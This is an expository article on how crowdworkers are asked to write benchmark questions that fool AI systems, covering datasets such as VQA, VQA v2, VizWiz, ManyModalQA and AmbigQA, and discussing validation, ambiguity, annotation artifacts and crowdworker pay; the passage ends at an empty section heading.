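# Asking crowdworkers to fool an AI system: how the instruction changes the difficulty of benchmark questions

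## How benchmark questions are collected, and what makes one difficult

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of test items with an answer key that researchers use to score and compare systems. Many benchmarks consist of questions people wrote for the purpose, for example about a paragraph of text or a photograph. When the questions are too easy, all the good systems score near the top and the benchmark no longer shows which are better. Benchmark builders therefore want harder questions, and one common way to get them is adversarial framing, which means telling the writers that their task is to fool an AI system. The system may be a real one that answers on the writer's screen, or it may not exist.

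*What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?* (Bowman and Dahl, 2021) defines a task as a skill that a model should show in a given format, such as answering multiple-choice questions about a passage. A benchmark is one concrete sample of that skill, with particular passages and questions and a scoring rule. There is no general way to prove that the sample represents the skill faithfully, so much depends on who wrote the questions and what instructions they had.

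### Piecework and the easy question

Bowman and Dahl noted in 2021 that most benchmarks for language understanding came at least in part from crowdworkers, people without special training who do small paid jobs over the internet. Amazon Mechanical Turk, one of the largest markets for such jobs, opened in late 2005 and closed on September 30, 2026. Amazon advertised it to businesses as a worldwide workforce on "a pay-per-task model". Kauffman (2026) writes in *Mechanical Turk is Closing. The Workers Who Built AI Are Still Here* that more than 500,000 workers had once signed up, and that many of them, including Kauffman, relied on it as a full-time job.

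*A Data-Driven Analysis of Workers' Earnings on Amazon Mechanical Turk* (Hara, Adams and colleagues, 2017) explains that a requester, such as a research group, posted a batch of tasks on the site at a fixed price each. Workers who met the requester's conditions could accept a task, complete it and submit it. The requester then approved the work and paid, or rejected it and paid nothing. Workers also earned nothing for time spent looking for tasks or on tasks they abandoned. From the logs of 2,676 workers between 2014 and 2017, Hara and colleagues calculated a median wage of about $2 an hour. Krista Pawloski, who started on the site in 2008, recalls in an In These Times article, *What the End of Amazon's MTurk Tells Us About Today's AI Race*, that requesters could refuse payment without consequences.

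When workers are paid 50 cents a question, one who writes a question every two minutes makes $15 an hour, and one who spends six minutes on each to make it subtle makes $5. The subtle question is also riskier, because a requester who misreads it may reject it. The worker then loses the 50 cents and ends up with a lower approval rate, which many requesters use to decide whom to admit. *SQuAD* (2016), a widely used set of questions about Wikipedia paragraphs, required a rate of 97%. The safest question to submit is a short one whose answer appears word for word in the passage. *What Ingredients Make for an Effective Crowdsourcing Protocol* (Nangia, Sugawara and colleagues, 2021) uses the economic term "market for lemons", which means a market where buyers cannot tell good products from bad and so do not pay extra for good ones.

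*Cascading Biases* (Malaviya, Bhatia and Yatskar, 2022) lists shortcuts that crowdworkers are likely to take when they write questions in a hurry, with a way to detect each. A writer may settle for the first acceptable question, which shows in short working times and few keystrokes. The answer often comes from the first or last sentence of the passage, because those are the easiest to remember. The writer may type the correct option before the wrong ones, because it is already in mind, or copy the passage's wording. Once a pattern such as "what year did this happen?" has worked, the writer may reuse it on every later passage. Each of these questions may be acceptable on its own, but a benchmark full of them is repetitive, and a model can do well on it by learning the writers' habits.

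The instructions themselves can encourage such habits. *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2018) examined a task in which workers read a sentence and wrote three more: one that was definitely true given the first, one that might be true, and one that was definitely not true. Workers can write the last one quickly by adding "not", and a model can then guess the label from that word without reading the original sentence. Gururangan and colleagues call these giveaways annotation artifacts. They suspect that some arose because workers imitated the worked example in the instructions, which turned running dogs into "animals outdoors".

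### Four ways to ask for a harder question

Standard collection, with no model present and no instruction to fool one, need not be careless. The builders of *SQuAD* showed workers good and bad examples with reasons, asked them to use their own words, and disabled copying and pasting from the paragraph. But suppose that a worker gets this (invented) passage:

> The Orrin ferry stopped running in 1962, three years after the bridge opened. Its captain, Mara Lund, bought the boat and turned it into a café. Her sister Elin, who had run the ticket office, refused to set foot in it. In 1971 the bridge closed for repairs, and for one summer the boat carried passengers across the river again.

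A worker in a hurry asks "When did the Orrin ferry stop running?", and a program that only matches words will find the answer, 1962, in the first sentence of the passage.

One remedy is to give the writer written criteria, an explicit list of the properties a question must have, as rules or as a grading rubric. The rubric of Nangia and colleagues asks whether a question is answerable and unambiguous, how closely a person would need to read the passage, how creative the question is, and whether the wrong options are distracting. Given the rule that a reader must combine two sentences, the worker might ask "What job had the café owner's sister done?" The second sentence shows that the café owner is Mara, and the third that her sister ran the ticket office. The trouble with criteria is that they take up room. Workers want to maximise their earnings and skip tasks with long, complicated directions,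 as Hannan, Jain and Bansal (2020), in *ManyModalQA*, point out. (How well rubrics and training work is a matter of evidence, and the evidence comes later.)

An instruction to fool a robot can be a single sentence. In 2015, workers writing questions for a visual question dataset had to stump an imaginary "smart robot". Workers can't test their questions on an imaginary robot, so they must guess what a machine would find hard. Someone who believes that machines are bad at understanding feelings might ask, "How did Elin feel about the café?" This question may or may not be hard for a real system, and the worker never finds out.

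With a model in the loop, the worker learns immediately whether a question fools it, because the model, known as the adversary model, answers each question as soon as the worker has written it. For example, the worker asks when the ferry stopped running, and the model correctly answers 1962. The worker then asks, "In what year did the ferry last carry passengers?" The model answers 1962 again, but the worker's own answer is 1971, so the question goes into the dataset. Bartolo, Roberts and colleagues (2020) stress this feedback in *Beat the AI* because it lets workers probe a model for weaknesses and target them.

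Adversarial filtering also uses a model, but only after the questions are written. The builder runs the model on them and throws out those it answers correctly. The writers don't see the results, so filtering cannot change how they write. Bartolo and colleagues use the term only for this offline step, while Bowman and Dahl also apply it to live collection.

Benchmark builders also combine these methods. For *Quoref*, Dasigi, Liu and colleagues (2019) required workers to write questions that a reader can answer only by recognising that two expressions in the passage refer to the same thing. An adversary model ran in the background and blocked any question it could answer. The rule was meant to ensure that the questions tested the intended skill, and the model was meant to catch questions with an obvious verbal clue.

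### What a low score can mean

The adversary model got the question about the ferry's last passengers wrong. That fact alone is compatible with four quite different situations.

The question may be hard only for the adversary model. Perhaps that model tends to pick the first date in a passage, while other models answer 1971 without difficulty. Bowman and Dahl object to benchmarks built from such failures because a new system can top the leaderboard by making different mistakes from the adversary's, without making fewer. They also object that these benchmarks leave out whatever the adversary already does well, even if it is an essential part of the skill.

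Or the question may be hard for models in general but easy for people, which is what most benchmark builders want. It may also be hard for people. Many readers might stop at the first sentence and answer 1962, though they would accept 1971 if someone showed them the last sentence. Such a question is sound, but whether it belongs in the benchmark depends on whether the builder wants to test something most people can do.

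Finally, the question may be faulty. It may be ambiguous, as when "the ferry" can mean either the boat, which carried passengers in 1971, or the ferry service, which ended in 1962. A person who takes it to mean the service and answers 1962 has made no mistake. A question may also have no answer in the passage, such as "How much did Mara pay for the boat?", whatever the worker enters as the key. Or the key may be wrong. If the worker asks when the ferry stopped running and enters 1971, the model's correct answer counts as a failure. When workers get a bonus for fooling the model, entering a false key is the easiest way to earn it.

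Keeping only the questions a model gets wrong increases the share that are faulty. Suppose that 50 questions in a batch of 1,000 are faulty, and that the model answers 90% of the sound ones correctly and none of the faulty ones. Discarding the questions it answers correctly leaves 95 sound questions and 50 faulty ones, which raises the faulty share from 5% to about 34%. A better model would leave fewer sound questions, so the faulty share would be even larger.

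### Two kinds of ambiguity

Benchmark builders use "ambiguous" for both a fault and a virtue. Answer ambiguity means that competent people answer a question differently because it has more than one reasonable reading or answer. Bowman and Dahl give a toy example: if Ed ate a burrito, did Ed eat a sandwich? They suppose that most speakers of American English would say no, but "many pedants and regulatory officials" have argued for yes. They distinguish this legitimate disagreement, which more careful workers or clearer guidelines would not remove, from careless labelling and vague guidelines.

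A question has source ambiguity when its wording does not reveal where the answer is. Hannan and colleagues wanted questions like this about Wikipedia pages that contain text, tables and images. Starting a question with "According to the table" would reveal the source. "Who was the mayor of Valence in 1694?" leaves the source ambiguous because the name could be in a paragraph or a list of mayors, but it has one agreed answer, which is clear to anyone who finds the right place. Source ambiguity can therefore make a question harder for a machine without making it less fair, whereas answer ambiguity makes the score unreliable.

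### Validation and the human-model gap

To find out which of the four situations holds, a builder needs answers from people other than the question's writer. Validation means having such people answer or check a question before it enters the benchmark. For example, *NewsQA* (2016), a set of questions about news articles, used three groups of workers. The first group wrote the questions. The second looked for the answers, and could reject a question as nonsensical or report that the article did not contain enough information. When members of the second group disagreed, a third group saw the competing answers and resolved the disagreement.

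The fooling rate is the share of submitted questions that the adversary model gets wrong. The claimed fooling rate is based on the writer's own answers, while the validated rate counts only questions whose answers other people have confirmed. In *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit* (Wallace, Williams and colleagues, 2021), workers earned the bonus for fooling the model only if the example also passed a check by others, so they could not profit from marking a wrong answer as correct.

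Bartolo and colleagues counted a question as answerable if at least one of three other people gave a matching answer. If a question has two equally good readings, and each person checking it has an even chance of agreeing with the writer, it passes this test with probability 1 − 0.5³, or 87.5%. If all three had to agree with the writer, it would pass only 12.5% of the time, but a sound question that a third of careful readers get wrong would also fail more often than not. A stricter rule therefore removes more faulty questions but also throws out more hard ones, and no threshold avoids both problems.

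The human-model gap is human accuracy minus model accuracy on the same questions, and it measures how much harder the questions are for the model than for people. The gap depends heavily on which model is used. Suppose people answer 95% of a set correctly, the adversary model 5%, and other models 90% on average. The gap is 90 points for the adversary but only 5 points for the other models. The builder produced most of the 90-point gap by keeping the questions the adversary failed. Sugawara, Nangia and colleagues (2022), in *What Makes Reading Comprehension Questions Difficult?*, therefore subtracted the average accuracy of eight models and left the adversary out.

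Five workers answered each question. Two of the answers, picked at random, determined whether the question was valid, and the other three measured human accuracy. Using the same answers for both purposes would have overstated human accuracy, because the validity check would already have removed questions those workers got wrong.

Even a well-measured gap doesn't show whether a question is hard for people or faulty, because both lower human accuracy and shrink the gap. Nangia and colleagues gave their validators an extra option, "Invalid question / No answer", so that they could report a fault instead of guessing. They also computed the gap separately for questions on which nearly everyone agreed. This removes most of the ambiguity in the answers, but it also excludes sound questions that people disagree on because they are difficult. When a question is too hard for ordinary readers, as in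 the expert exams of 2025 and 2026, non-experts' wrong answers don't show whether it is sound, so the validators have to know the subject.

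## Asking workers to stump an imaginary robot: the VQA dataset of 2015

Visual question answering is the task of answering an ordinary-language question about a picture. In 2015, *VQA*, by Antol, Agrawal and colleagues, introduced a dataset for this task with about a hundred times as many images as its predecessors. It contains 204,721 photographs of everyday scenes from the existing MS COCO collection and 50,000 clipart scenes. For each image, three Mechanical Turk workers wrote one question each, which gave 764,163 questions in total, and ten other workers answered each question.

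Questions like "What color is the cat?" test little beyond recognising objects, so the team also wanted some that required common sense, such as what sound the animal in the picture makes. Every question had to require looking at the picture.

### Toddler, alien or robot

The team ran pilots to find a wording that would draw such questions. Workers looked at an image and wrote a question they believed a "toddler", an "alien" or a "smart robot" would have trouble answering. Antol and colleagues report that the robot version drew the most interesting and diverse questions, and they used it for the whole dataset.

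They give no numbers to support this. They report the finding in one sentence, without mentioning difficulty, how many workers took part, or how they judged interest and diversity. Since all three versions ask workers to outwit someone, the pilots can't show whether the robot version produces harder questions than standard collection would.

The robot may have worked better than the other two because workers didn't know its weaknesses. They could stump a toddler with a question that only needs some schooling, or an alien with one that only needs knowledge of human customs. Few workers in 2015 probably had a clear idea of what a machine finds hard, so they may have tried a wider range of questions. This is a guess that the pilots did not test.

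### What the instruction demanded

Agrawal, Lu and colleagues (2015), in a longer version of *VQA* by the same team, reproduce the whole form that workers saw. Most of its statements about the robot can be turned into ordinary written criteria:

| What workers read | The same demand as a plain rule |
|---|---|
| The robot can recognise objects and their positions, the type of scene, people's expressions and poses, colours and textures | Don't ask only what something is, where it is or what it looks like |
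| The robot already knows the answers to the questions listed below the image | Don't repeat what earlier writers asked |
| Any human can easily answer the question | The question must be easy for people |
| A human should need the image to answer | General knowledge must not be enough |
| "Your task is to stump this smart robot!" | None |

The first two rows describe a machine but serve as criteria for which questions workers should avoid. The listed questions were those that the first or second worker had written about the same image. Agrawal and colleagues explain that they said the robot knew the answers so that workers would ask something different. The third and fourth rows are about people and hardly involve the robot, and only the last row is purely adversarial framing.

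The form also listed rules and warned that the team would reject work that broke them. Workers had to ask one thing at a time, avoid questions that would suit many other scenes, and not reuse a question from image to image. Because workers received these rules along with the instruction to stump the robot, the dataset can't show the effect of that instruction alone.

The disguised criteria seem to have had a limited effect. The robot supposedly knew every colour, yet 8.98% of the questions about photographs begin with "what color". Another 3.60% begin with "is there" and 2.90% with "where", although the robot could name and locate all the objects. Some of these questions may be harder than their first words suggest. The 10.28% that begin with "how many" are consistent with the criteria, because the list of abilities doesn't include counting.

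The form did not require workers to write questions with only one reasonable answer. The closest requirement was that any human could easily answer the question, but ten people can all find a question easy and still answer it differently. The answering stage did not remove faulty questions either. Workers who were given a nonsensical question had to answer as best they could and mark themselves unsure.

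Hannan and colleagues later asked workers to stump an imaginary robot in order to collect questions with source ambiguity. In 2021, workers for two visual datasets tried to fool a real model instead.

### What the workers wrote

Most questions are four to ten words long, and 89.32% of the answers about photographs are a single word. The most common opening is "what is" (13.84%). Only 1.20% of questions begin with "why", the type that most needs common sense according to a survey of workers.

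The answer is yes or no for 38.37% of the questions about photographs and 40.66% of those about clipart. Such questions can require reasoning. To answer "Does this person have 20/20 vision?", someone has to notice a clue such as a pair of glasses and draw a conclusion from it. But yes/no answers are easy to guess, especially since 58.83% of them are "yes".

Agrawal and colleagues measured how well people's answers matched those of the ten workers when they saw the photograph, when they saw only a one-sentence caption, and when they saw only the question:

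| Answer type | Share of questions | With the image | With a caption only | With the question only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes/no | 38% | 95.77% | 78.97% | 67.60% |
| Number | 12% | 83.39% | 39.68% | 25.77% |
| Other | 49% | 72.67% | 44.41% | 21.22% |
| All | 100% | 83.30% | 57.47% | 40.81% |

People who never saw the picture still scored 40.81%, although the form's instructions required questions that could not be answered without it. Much of this score comes from guessing. A program that answers "yes" to every yes/no question scores about 71% on them, slightly more than people without the image. Blind guessing rarely works on the open questions, the last group in the table, and the requirement was more effective for them.

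The team's best model scored 58.16%, about 25 points below humans. The image contributed little to that score. On another part of the test data, the model scored 57.75% with the image, while a version that read only the question scored 50.39%.

The team also checked, indirectly, whether the questions were ones that any human could answer. They showed 10,000 of them to ten workers each and asked for the youngest age group that could answer correctly. The workers chose ages 3–4 for 15.3%, 5–8 for 39.7%, 9–12 for 28.4%, 13–17 for 11.2%, and adults for 5.5%. By this measure most writers followed the instruction, though "How many calories are in this pizza?" and "Is this a Flemish bricklaying pattern?" clearly break it. As Agrawal and colleagues point out, the ratings reflect what adults believe about children, and no children were tested. Still, the ratings were somewhat related to difficulty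 for machines, since the best model's accuracy fell from 61.07% on the questions for the youngest group to 47.83% on those for adults.

### A scoring rule that accepts both answers

With ten answers to each question and no official key, the team needed a way to score a system. They used

accuracy = min(n/3, 1),

where n is the number of people who gave exactly the same answer as the system, after the removal of capital letters, punctuation and articles. An answer that three people gave earns full credit, one that two people gave earns two thirds, and one that nobody gave earns nothing.

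If ten people answer "Does this picture look scary?" and split five to five, a system that answers either "yes" or "no" agrees with five of them and scores min(5/3, 1) = 1. (The team averaged the score over the ten ways of leaving one person out, but at least four people then remain on each side, so the result is the same.) Human accuracy doesn't reveal the disagreement either, because each person's answer matches four of the other nine, so people also score 100%.

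Kafle and Kanan (2016), in *Visual Question Answering*, found that both "yes" and "no" earn full credit on more than 13% of the yes/no questions about photographs. For example, four people answered yes to "Would you like to fly in that?" and six answered no. They calculated that always answering "yes" to the yes/no questions scores 71%, even though "yes" is the majority answer to only 58% of them.

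The same rule doesn't penalize ambiguity when people split into two large groups, but it lowers every system's score when their answers scatter widely. Kafle and Kanan show a photograph with the question "Where is the dog?" People answered "inside", "feeding station", "near food bowl" and several other things. All of these are right, but each earns full credit only if at least three people used the same words. For over 59% of the "why" questions, fewer than three people gave the same answer, so a perfect score is impossible.

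### Why people disagreed

Gurari and Grauman (2016), in *Visual Question*, looked at the raw answers to 459,861 of the questions. For about half, at least two of the ten people gave an answer other than the most common one. For questions about photographs, all ten agreed on only 54% of those with yes/no answers, 35% of those with numerical answers, and 22% of the rest. The 54% is far below the 95.77% that people score on yes/no questions under the official rule. For open questions, the counts overstate the disagreement somewhat because answers with the same meaning, such as "minor" and "underage", are counted as different.

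They then trained programs to predict whether at least nine of the ten people would agree. The wording of the question predicted agreement better than the image did for every type of answer, and adding the image helped only with counting. Their best program used the question's length, its first two words, and an estimate of how many prominent objects the image contained. It predicted with high confidence that people would agree on questions beginning with "what room" and disagree on those beginning with "why".

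Gurari and Grauman wanted to save money on answers. Their system would buy five answers to a question when it expected disagreement and one otherwise, and it captured the same variety of answers with at least 20% less work. If a question's first words already suggest disagreement, a collection form could also warn the writer before anyone pays for an answer.

In *Why Does a Visual Question Have Different Answers?*, Bhattacharya, Li and Gurari (2019) took questions whose ten answers were not all identical: 15,034 from the second version of the VQA dataset and 29,921 from VizWiz, a collection of questions that blind people asked about their own photographs. Five workers looked at each question with its answers and chose from nine possible reasons for the differences. Ambiguity was the most common reason; at least two workers chose it for 81.3% of the questions.

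That figure should be read with caution, because workers usually agreed on several reasons for the same question, and ambiguity tended to appear together with synonyms or different levels of detail. Many of the "ambiguous" questions may only have drawn different names for the same thing, such as "plane" and "Boeing". Others were truly ambiguous, such as "Where are the baby elephants?", which received the answers "right", "on the grass" and "next to mom and dad". Bhattacharya and colleagues suspected that the writers of such questions had made them ambiguous on purpose to stump the robot.

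The comparison with VizWiz weakens this suspicion as a general explanation. The blind people who asked the VizWiz questions had no robot to fool, yet ambiguity, synonyms and level of detail were the three most common reasons there too, in similar proportions. The two sets differed in their share of difficult questions, which require expertise, a special skill or a lot of effort, such as counting a field full of sheep. About 12% of the robot questions were difficult, compared with 3% of the VizWiz questions. This is some evidence that the instruction made questions harder for people without making them more ambiguous. The evidence on ambiguity is weaker, however, because *VQA Therapy* (2023) found that the two sets differed by more than 10% on ambiguity among questions for which people had marked where in the image the answers lay.

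### Language shortcuts and the second version

A program could do surprisingly well on the dataset without looking at the image. Goyal, Khot and colleagues (2016) report in *Making the V in VQA Matter* that "tennis" is the right answer to 41% of the questions that begin with "What sport is", and "2" to 39% of those that begin with "How many". Always answering "yes" to questions that begin with "Do you see a" scores 87%.

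Part of the trouble is that workers were looking at the image while they wrote. People ask whether there is a clock tower when they can see one. The bias can also be toward "no", as Zhang, Goyal and colleagues (2015) found for the clipart scenes in *Yin and Yang*. Answering "no" to the 22 questions that began with "are there leaves on" scored 98.18%, because workers mentioned leaves only when the trees were bare. A model given only the questions scored 78.9% on the clipart yes/no questions.

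These questions could satisfy every rule on the form. Someone who hasn't seen the picture has no obvious way to know whether it contains a clock tower, so the worker has good reason to think the image is needed. The shortcut appears only across thousands of questions, and each worker saw one image with at most two earlier questions. Because the robot was imaginary, workers also never saw it guess an answer correctly, which could have warned them.

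Both teams attacked the problem by changing the images. Zhang and colleagues gave workers a clipart scene with a yes/no question and had them alter the scene, as little as possible, so that the answer changed. For "Is a cloud covering the sun?", a worker could drag the sun into open sky. The model that read only the questions had nothing to go on when the same question appeared once with "yes" and once with "no", and its score fell from 79% to 66%. (It stayed above 50% because the scoring rule gives credit for minority answers.)

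Photographs are harder to rearrange, so Goyal and colleagues showed workers a question, its answer and the 24 photographs most similar to the original. Workers had to pick one for which the question still made sense but had a different answer. For example, "What is the woman doing?" makes sense only if the picture contains a woman. The team used qualification tests to make sure workers understood this. Ten new people then answered the question for the chosen photograph.

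For 22% of the questions, workers found no suitable photograph, often because the object was small or the required answer was rare, such as a banana that isn't yellow. In about 9% of cases, the majority answer among the ten new ones was the same as before, because workers disagreed or the person who chose the picture made a mistake. The resulting dataset, VQA v2, has about 1.1 million image-question pairs.

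Models trained on the first version did worse on the second. The accuracy of the winner of the 2016 competition on the dataset dropped from 60.36% to 54.22%, and that of a model that read only the questions from 48.21% to 41.40%. Retraining the winner on the same amount of balanced data raised its accuracy only to 56.08%, so the new pairs were harder even for a model trained on similar ones.

Goyal and colleagues removed much of the advantage of guessing from a question's wording without asking anyone to write harder questions. They kept the old wording, gave workers an explicit rule for choosing images, and tested whether the workers understood it. This method could not fix questions that were subjective or vague to begin with.

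### Questions from people who needed the answer

Antol and colleagues mentioned helping visually impaired people as one use of visual question answering. *VizWiz Grand Challenge*, by Gurari, Li and colleagues, presents a dataset of questions that such people asked. The questions came from a phone application, released in 2011, that let a blind person take a photograph, record a spoken question and receive an answer from a remote helper. After removing material that might reveal someone's identity or cause offence, the researchers had 31,173 questions and collected ten new answers to each.

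The most common question in VizWiz is "What is this?". The people who answered the questions judged that 28.63% could not be answered from the image, for instance because the photograph was blurred or missed the object. Models of the time trained on VQA v2 scored about 14% on VizWiz, against 75% for people. One reason is that only 824 of the 3,000 most frequent answers in VizWiz are also among the 3,000 most frequent in VQA v2.

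Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Vision Skills Needed to Answer Visual Questions*, had workers judge which skills were needed for 22,204 answerable VizWiz questions and 5,034 from VQA v2. Nearly all the questions in both sets involved recognising an object. Reading text was necessary for 45.33% of the VizWiz questions but 5.72% of those from VQA v2. Counting was necessary for 1.49% in VizWiz and 16.56% in VQA v2. The VQA v2 sample was chosen to cover different types of answer, which may have raised the share of counting, but even in the full first version of the dataset 12.31% of the answers are numbers. More than one skill was needed for 62% of the VizWiz questions and 37% of those from VQA v2.

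By this measure, people who wanted to know what was in a package asked more complex questions than people who were trying to outwit a machine. Zeng and colleagues attribute the differences partly to the fact that the workers, unlike blind people, could see the image. They often named the object in the question, as in "Is there celery?", so the system only had to confirm it.

The instruction doesn't fully explain the mismatch, because the photographs differ as well. The robot's listed abilities include neither reading nor counting, so workers could have used either to stump it, but they asked about counting far more often. MS COCO's photographs show scenes full of everyday objects, whereas blind people often photographed a box or a bottle to learn what it contained. A dataset builder who wanted more questions about text could have kept the robot instruction and used different photographs.

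Workers wrote the VQA v2 questions to stump a machine. Yet for questions that involved recognising objects or colours, Zeng and colleagues found that people's answers varied more in VizWiz than in VQA v2, although nobody had written the VizWiz questions to be hard.

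## Asking workers to fool a robot with ambiguous questions: ManyModalQA

Hannan and colleagues reused the imaginary robot from 2015 for a narrower purpose. Workers writing for their dataset, ManyModalQA, had to fool the robot by asking a question about a Wikipedia page without revealing whether the answer was in the text, a table or an image. The team also explained why they chose this game over a list of written criteria, and other researchers' experiments are relevant to their reason.

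### One answer, three places to look

Each system tested receives a question along with a page's text, tables and images. It must decide which of these to search and then find the answer there. Each answer comes from a single source, so the system never has to combine information from, for example, an image and a table.

The question about who was mayor of Valence in 1694 only hints at its source. The word "who" makes a photograph unlikely, and the exact year suggests a list of officeholders. Source ambiguity is therefore a matter of degree. The question comes with a page, so it is clear which Valence the writer meant.

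Questions about images are harder to disguise. Suppose the page about the invented Orrin ferry also has a photograph of the boat and a table of its specifications. "What colour is the boat?" is probably about the photograph, because an encyclopedia rarely describes what its readers can see. "How many funnels did the ferry have?" is more ambiguous, because the same answer could come from the text, the table or a count of the funnels in the photograph.

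To make sure that questions had one agreed answer, Hannan and colleagues kept a question only if two out of three people agreed. If those two only had to agree with each other, a question with two equally good answers would always pass, because at least two of three people choosing between two answers will pick the same one. If they had to match the writer's answer, it would pass half the time. Either rule would remove most questions that drew many different answers. Agreement among annotators was 92.58%, which suggests that evenly split questions were fairly uncommon too.

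### The case for a game

Hannan and colleagues argue that a full list of criteria would have driven workers away, since workers tend to skip tasks with long directions. Telling workers to fool a robot met many of these criteria without listing them.

Trying to fool the robot could lead workers to meet some of the criteria. They would have a reason to avoid naming the source in the question, which tells the robot where to look, and copying a sentence from the page, which makes the answer easy to find. But the game gives workers no reason to write questions with a single answer, since a question with several defensible answers would also fool the robot. That requirement needed a rule or a check.

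Workers received 5 to 6 cents a question, so they had to write one every 90 to 108 seconds to earn $2 an hour, roughly the median wage on Mechanical Turk at the time. Reading 200 words of directions at 240 words a minute takes 50 seconds, about half the time available for the first question. That adds only a second per question for someone who writes fifty, but a worker deciding whether to accept the task doesn't know if it will be worth doing fifty times.

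Wu and Quinn (2017), in *Confusing the Crowd*, tested how instructions affect workers' willingness to accept a task. On Mechanical Turk, they posted eight versions of a job that involved extracting information from a picture. One version broke seven common rules for writing instructions, and each of the others followed just one. Fifteen workers completed each version, earning 75 cents apiece.

Uptake, the share of people who accepted the task after viewing it, was significantly lower for only one version, the one that spelled out the criteria for accepting or rejecting work. Its uptake was 45 percentage points below that of the version that broke every rule. It was also the longest, at 199 words, while the other versions averaged about 91. Wu and Quinn attribute the low uptake to length, but their experiment can't separate length from content. A detailed account of what leads to rejection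 may frighten workers away even if it is short.

This supports the claim that workers avoid long lists of criteria, but it doesn't show that such lists lead to worse work. Accuracy with the long version was within 4 points of accuracy with the version that broke every rule, though with so few workers the study could only have detected a difference of 32 points or more. Low uptake mainly means a longer wait for results, which a builder who is not in a hurry may accept.

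Pay may matter more than the directions. Han, Roitero and colleagues (2021), in *The Impact of Task Abandonment in Crowdsourcing*, asked 100 Mechanical Turk workers to rate what makes them give up on a task, from 1 for no influence to 5 for high influence. Pay averaged 4.47 and completion time 4.38, while the clarity of the task averaged 3.64. About 30% said they usually quit after previewing the task and reading the instructions. In their own words, 24% complained of poor instructions, so a requester can also lose workers by explaining too little. At 5 cents a question, long directions are a serious burden, but a requester can make up for them by paying more.

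A more radical objection is that workers may not read the instructions. Rothwell, Carter and colleagues found in *Job Complexity and User Attention in Crowdsourcing Microtasks* that most workers did not, even when the instructions were very brief. If the ManyModalQA workers also skipped instructions, neither a list of criteria nor a paragraph about a robot would have helped. A game described in one sentence has an advantage because workers can read it at a glance.

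### What the workers still had to be told

Hannan and colleagues did not give any group of workers the written list, so they could not compare the two approaches. The game still required written criteria, so the workers received both, as in 2015. The form defined what the team meant by an ambiguous question, showed valid and invalid examples, and included a list headed "Additional stipulations".

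The game also produced questions about images that were too simple, so the team added captions and filtered questions by hand. The workers of 2015 had likewise asked about colours, even though their robot could recognise every colour. Workers may have underestimated what a machine could recognise, or chosen the quickest question the form allowed.

### How well the wording hid the source

To measure source ambiguity, Hannan and colleagues trained a network to guess from the question alone whether the answer was in text, a table or an image. The network was right 92.65% of the time on questions from existing datasets and 77.49% of the time on the new test set, so the team concluded that the new questions were more ambiguous.

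Random guessing among three sources would be right about a third of the time, so 77.49% means that the wording usually reveals the source. If the network always recognises the source when the wording reveals it and otherwise guesses at random, about 34% of the new questions don't reveal their source, compared with 11% of the older ones. The true shares may differ, because a network can miss clues that a person would notice, or guess well from weak hints. When the team replaced the network with RoBERTa, a stronger language model, accuracy rose to 95.44% on the older questions and 81.35% on the new ones. The gap shrank only from 15 points to 14, so it isn't simply the result of using a weak network.

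A more serious problem with the comparison is that the network could identify the source of an older question just by recognising which dataset the question came from. For the new questions, the network learned from ManyModalQA's own fine-tuning set. For the older ones, it learned from 1,800 questions drawn from three datasets, each covering a different source. Different teams had collected these datasets with different instructions and materials, and a network can learn their usual topics and phrases. If one dataset has many questions about kitchens and another has many about election results, the word "spatula" is enough to identify the source, even though a text could contain the answer to a question about a spatula.

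All the ManyModalQA questions are about Wikipedia pages, and the question writers received similar instructions. These similarities alone remove many clues, even if no one tries to fool a robot, so they account for some unknown part of the 15-point gap. A fair test would have needed a second group of workers to write questions about the same text, tables and images without the robot.

The same shortcut appears in *UniversalRAG* (2025), which describes a system that looks up material before answering. A component called a router decides what type of material to search for each question. No correct labels existed for training the router, so the developers labelled each question according to the dataset it came from. A router trained this way may also learn to recognise datasets, and a high score on similar questions would not reveal the mistake.

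### Where the difficulty came from

People answered 91.58% of the ManyModalQA questions correctly, while the team's baseline system scored 39.73%. The system first guessed whether the answer was in text, a table or an image, then passed the question to an existing model for that type of source. The gap of about 52 points between people and the system seems to show that questions that don't reveal their source are very hard for machines.

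When Hannan and colleagues told the system the correct source for every question, its score rose only to 46.26%, so not knowing the source accounts for less than 7 of the 52 points in the gap. The system lost the other 45 because its models often failed to answer even when they had the right source.

Hiding the source would have a larger effect on a system with better models. A system that answered perfectly whenever it chose the right source, but chose as badly as the team's network, could lose up to 22.5 points. The robot instruction may also have made the answers harder to extract, for instance by discouraging workers from copying the page's wording. This effect can't be estimated without questions from workers who weren't asked to fool a robot.

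### Ambiguous questions from people who were only curious

Min, Michael and colleagues (2020), in *AMBIGQA*, found that questions are often ambiguous even when nobody wrote them to be hard. They took 14,042 questions that people had typed into Google and had workers search Wikipedia for every plausible answer. More than half of the questions in the development and test sets had several. For example, someone had asked when the first Harry Potter film came out, which could mean its London premiere on November 4, 2001, or its release in cinemas on November 16.

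This is answer ambiguity, which Hannan and colleagues wanted to avoid. Min and colleagues kept it and asked systems to give all the answers, each with a rewritten question that it alone answers. They sorted 100 of the ambiguous questions by type, and some belonged to more than one:

| What is unclear | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Which event | 39% | The season of *Grey's Anatomy* in which two characters marry: informally in season 5, legally in season 7 |
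| Which property | 27% | The number of episodes in a season, with or without a bonus episode |
| Which person or thing | 23% | The career record of Clay Matthews, a name shared by two American football players |
| What sort of answer | 16% | Who sings a song: the group or its lead singer |
| What time | 13% | When the "new" season of a series starts |
| Which of two questions | 3% | Who was British prime minister and viceroy during a certain campaign |

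A writer would struggle to notice most of these ambiguities by rereading the question. One of the team's programs classified questions as ambiguous or not from their text alone with 67% accuracy, compared with 60% for always choosing the more common label. People often notice the second meaning only after reading the relevant pages, so an instruction such as "make sure there is only one answer" is hard to follow without a search.

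Finding the answers took much more effort than fooling an imaginary robot. Min and colleagues paid 75 cents a question, at least twelve times what the ManyModalQA workers received, and another 15 cents to the people who checked the results. They selected workers with a qualification test, admitted only those who worked on the task full time, and gave them quick, detailed feedback. Even so, when two workers independently answered the same question, their lists of answers scored only 60.8 out of 100 for agreement. Checking helped, and on a sample of 50 questions the checked lists scored 89.0 for agreement with the researchers' own.

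The people who typed these questions could hardly have revealed where the answer was, since they had not seen it. Workers could likewise produce source ambiguity by writing questions before they see the page, but they couldn't check that each question has exactly one answer. Workers who can see the page can check this, but they tend to give away the source. Hannan and colleagues used the robot to get questions with a single answer and an ambiguous source, though no experiment has compared this method with hiding the page.

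### Searching, curating and asking the crowd

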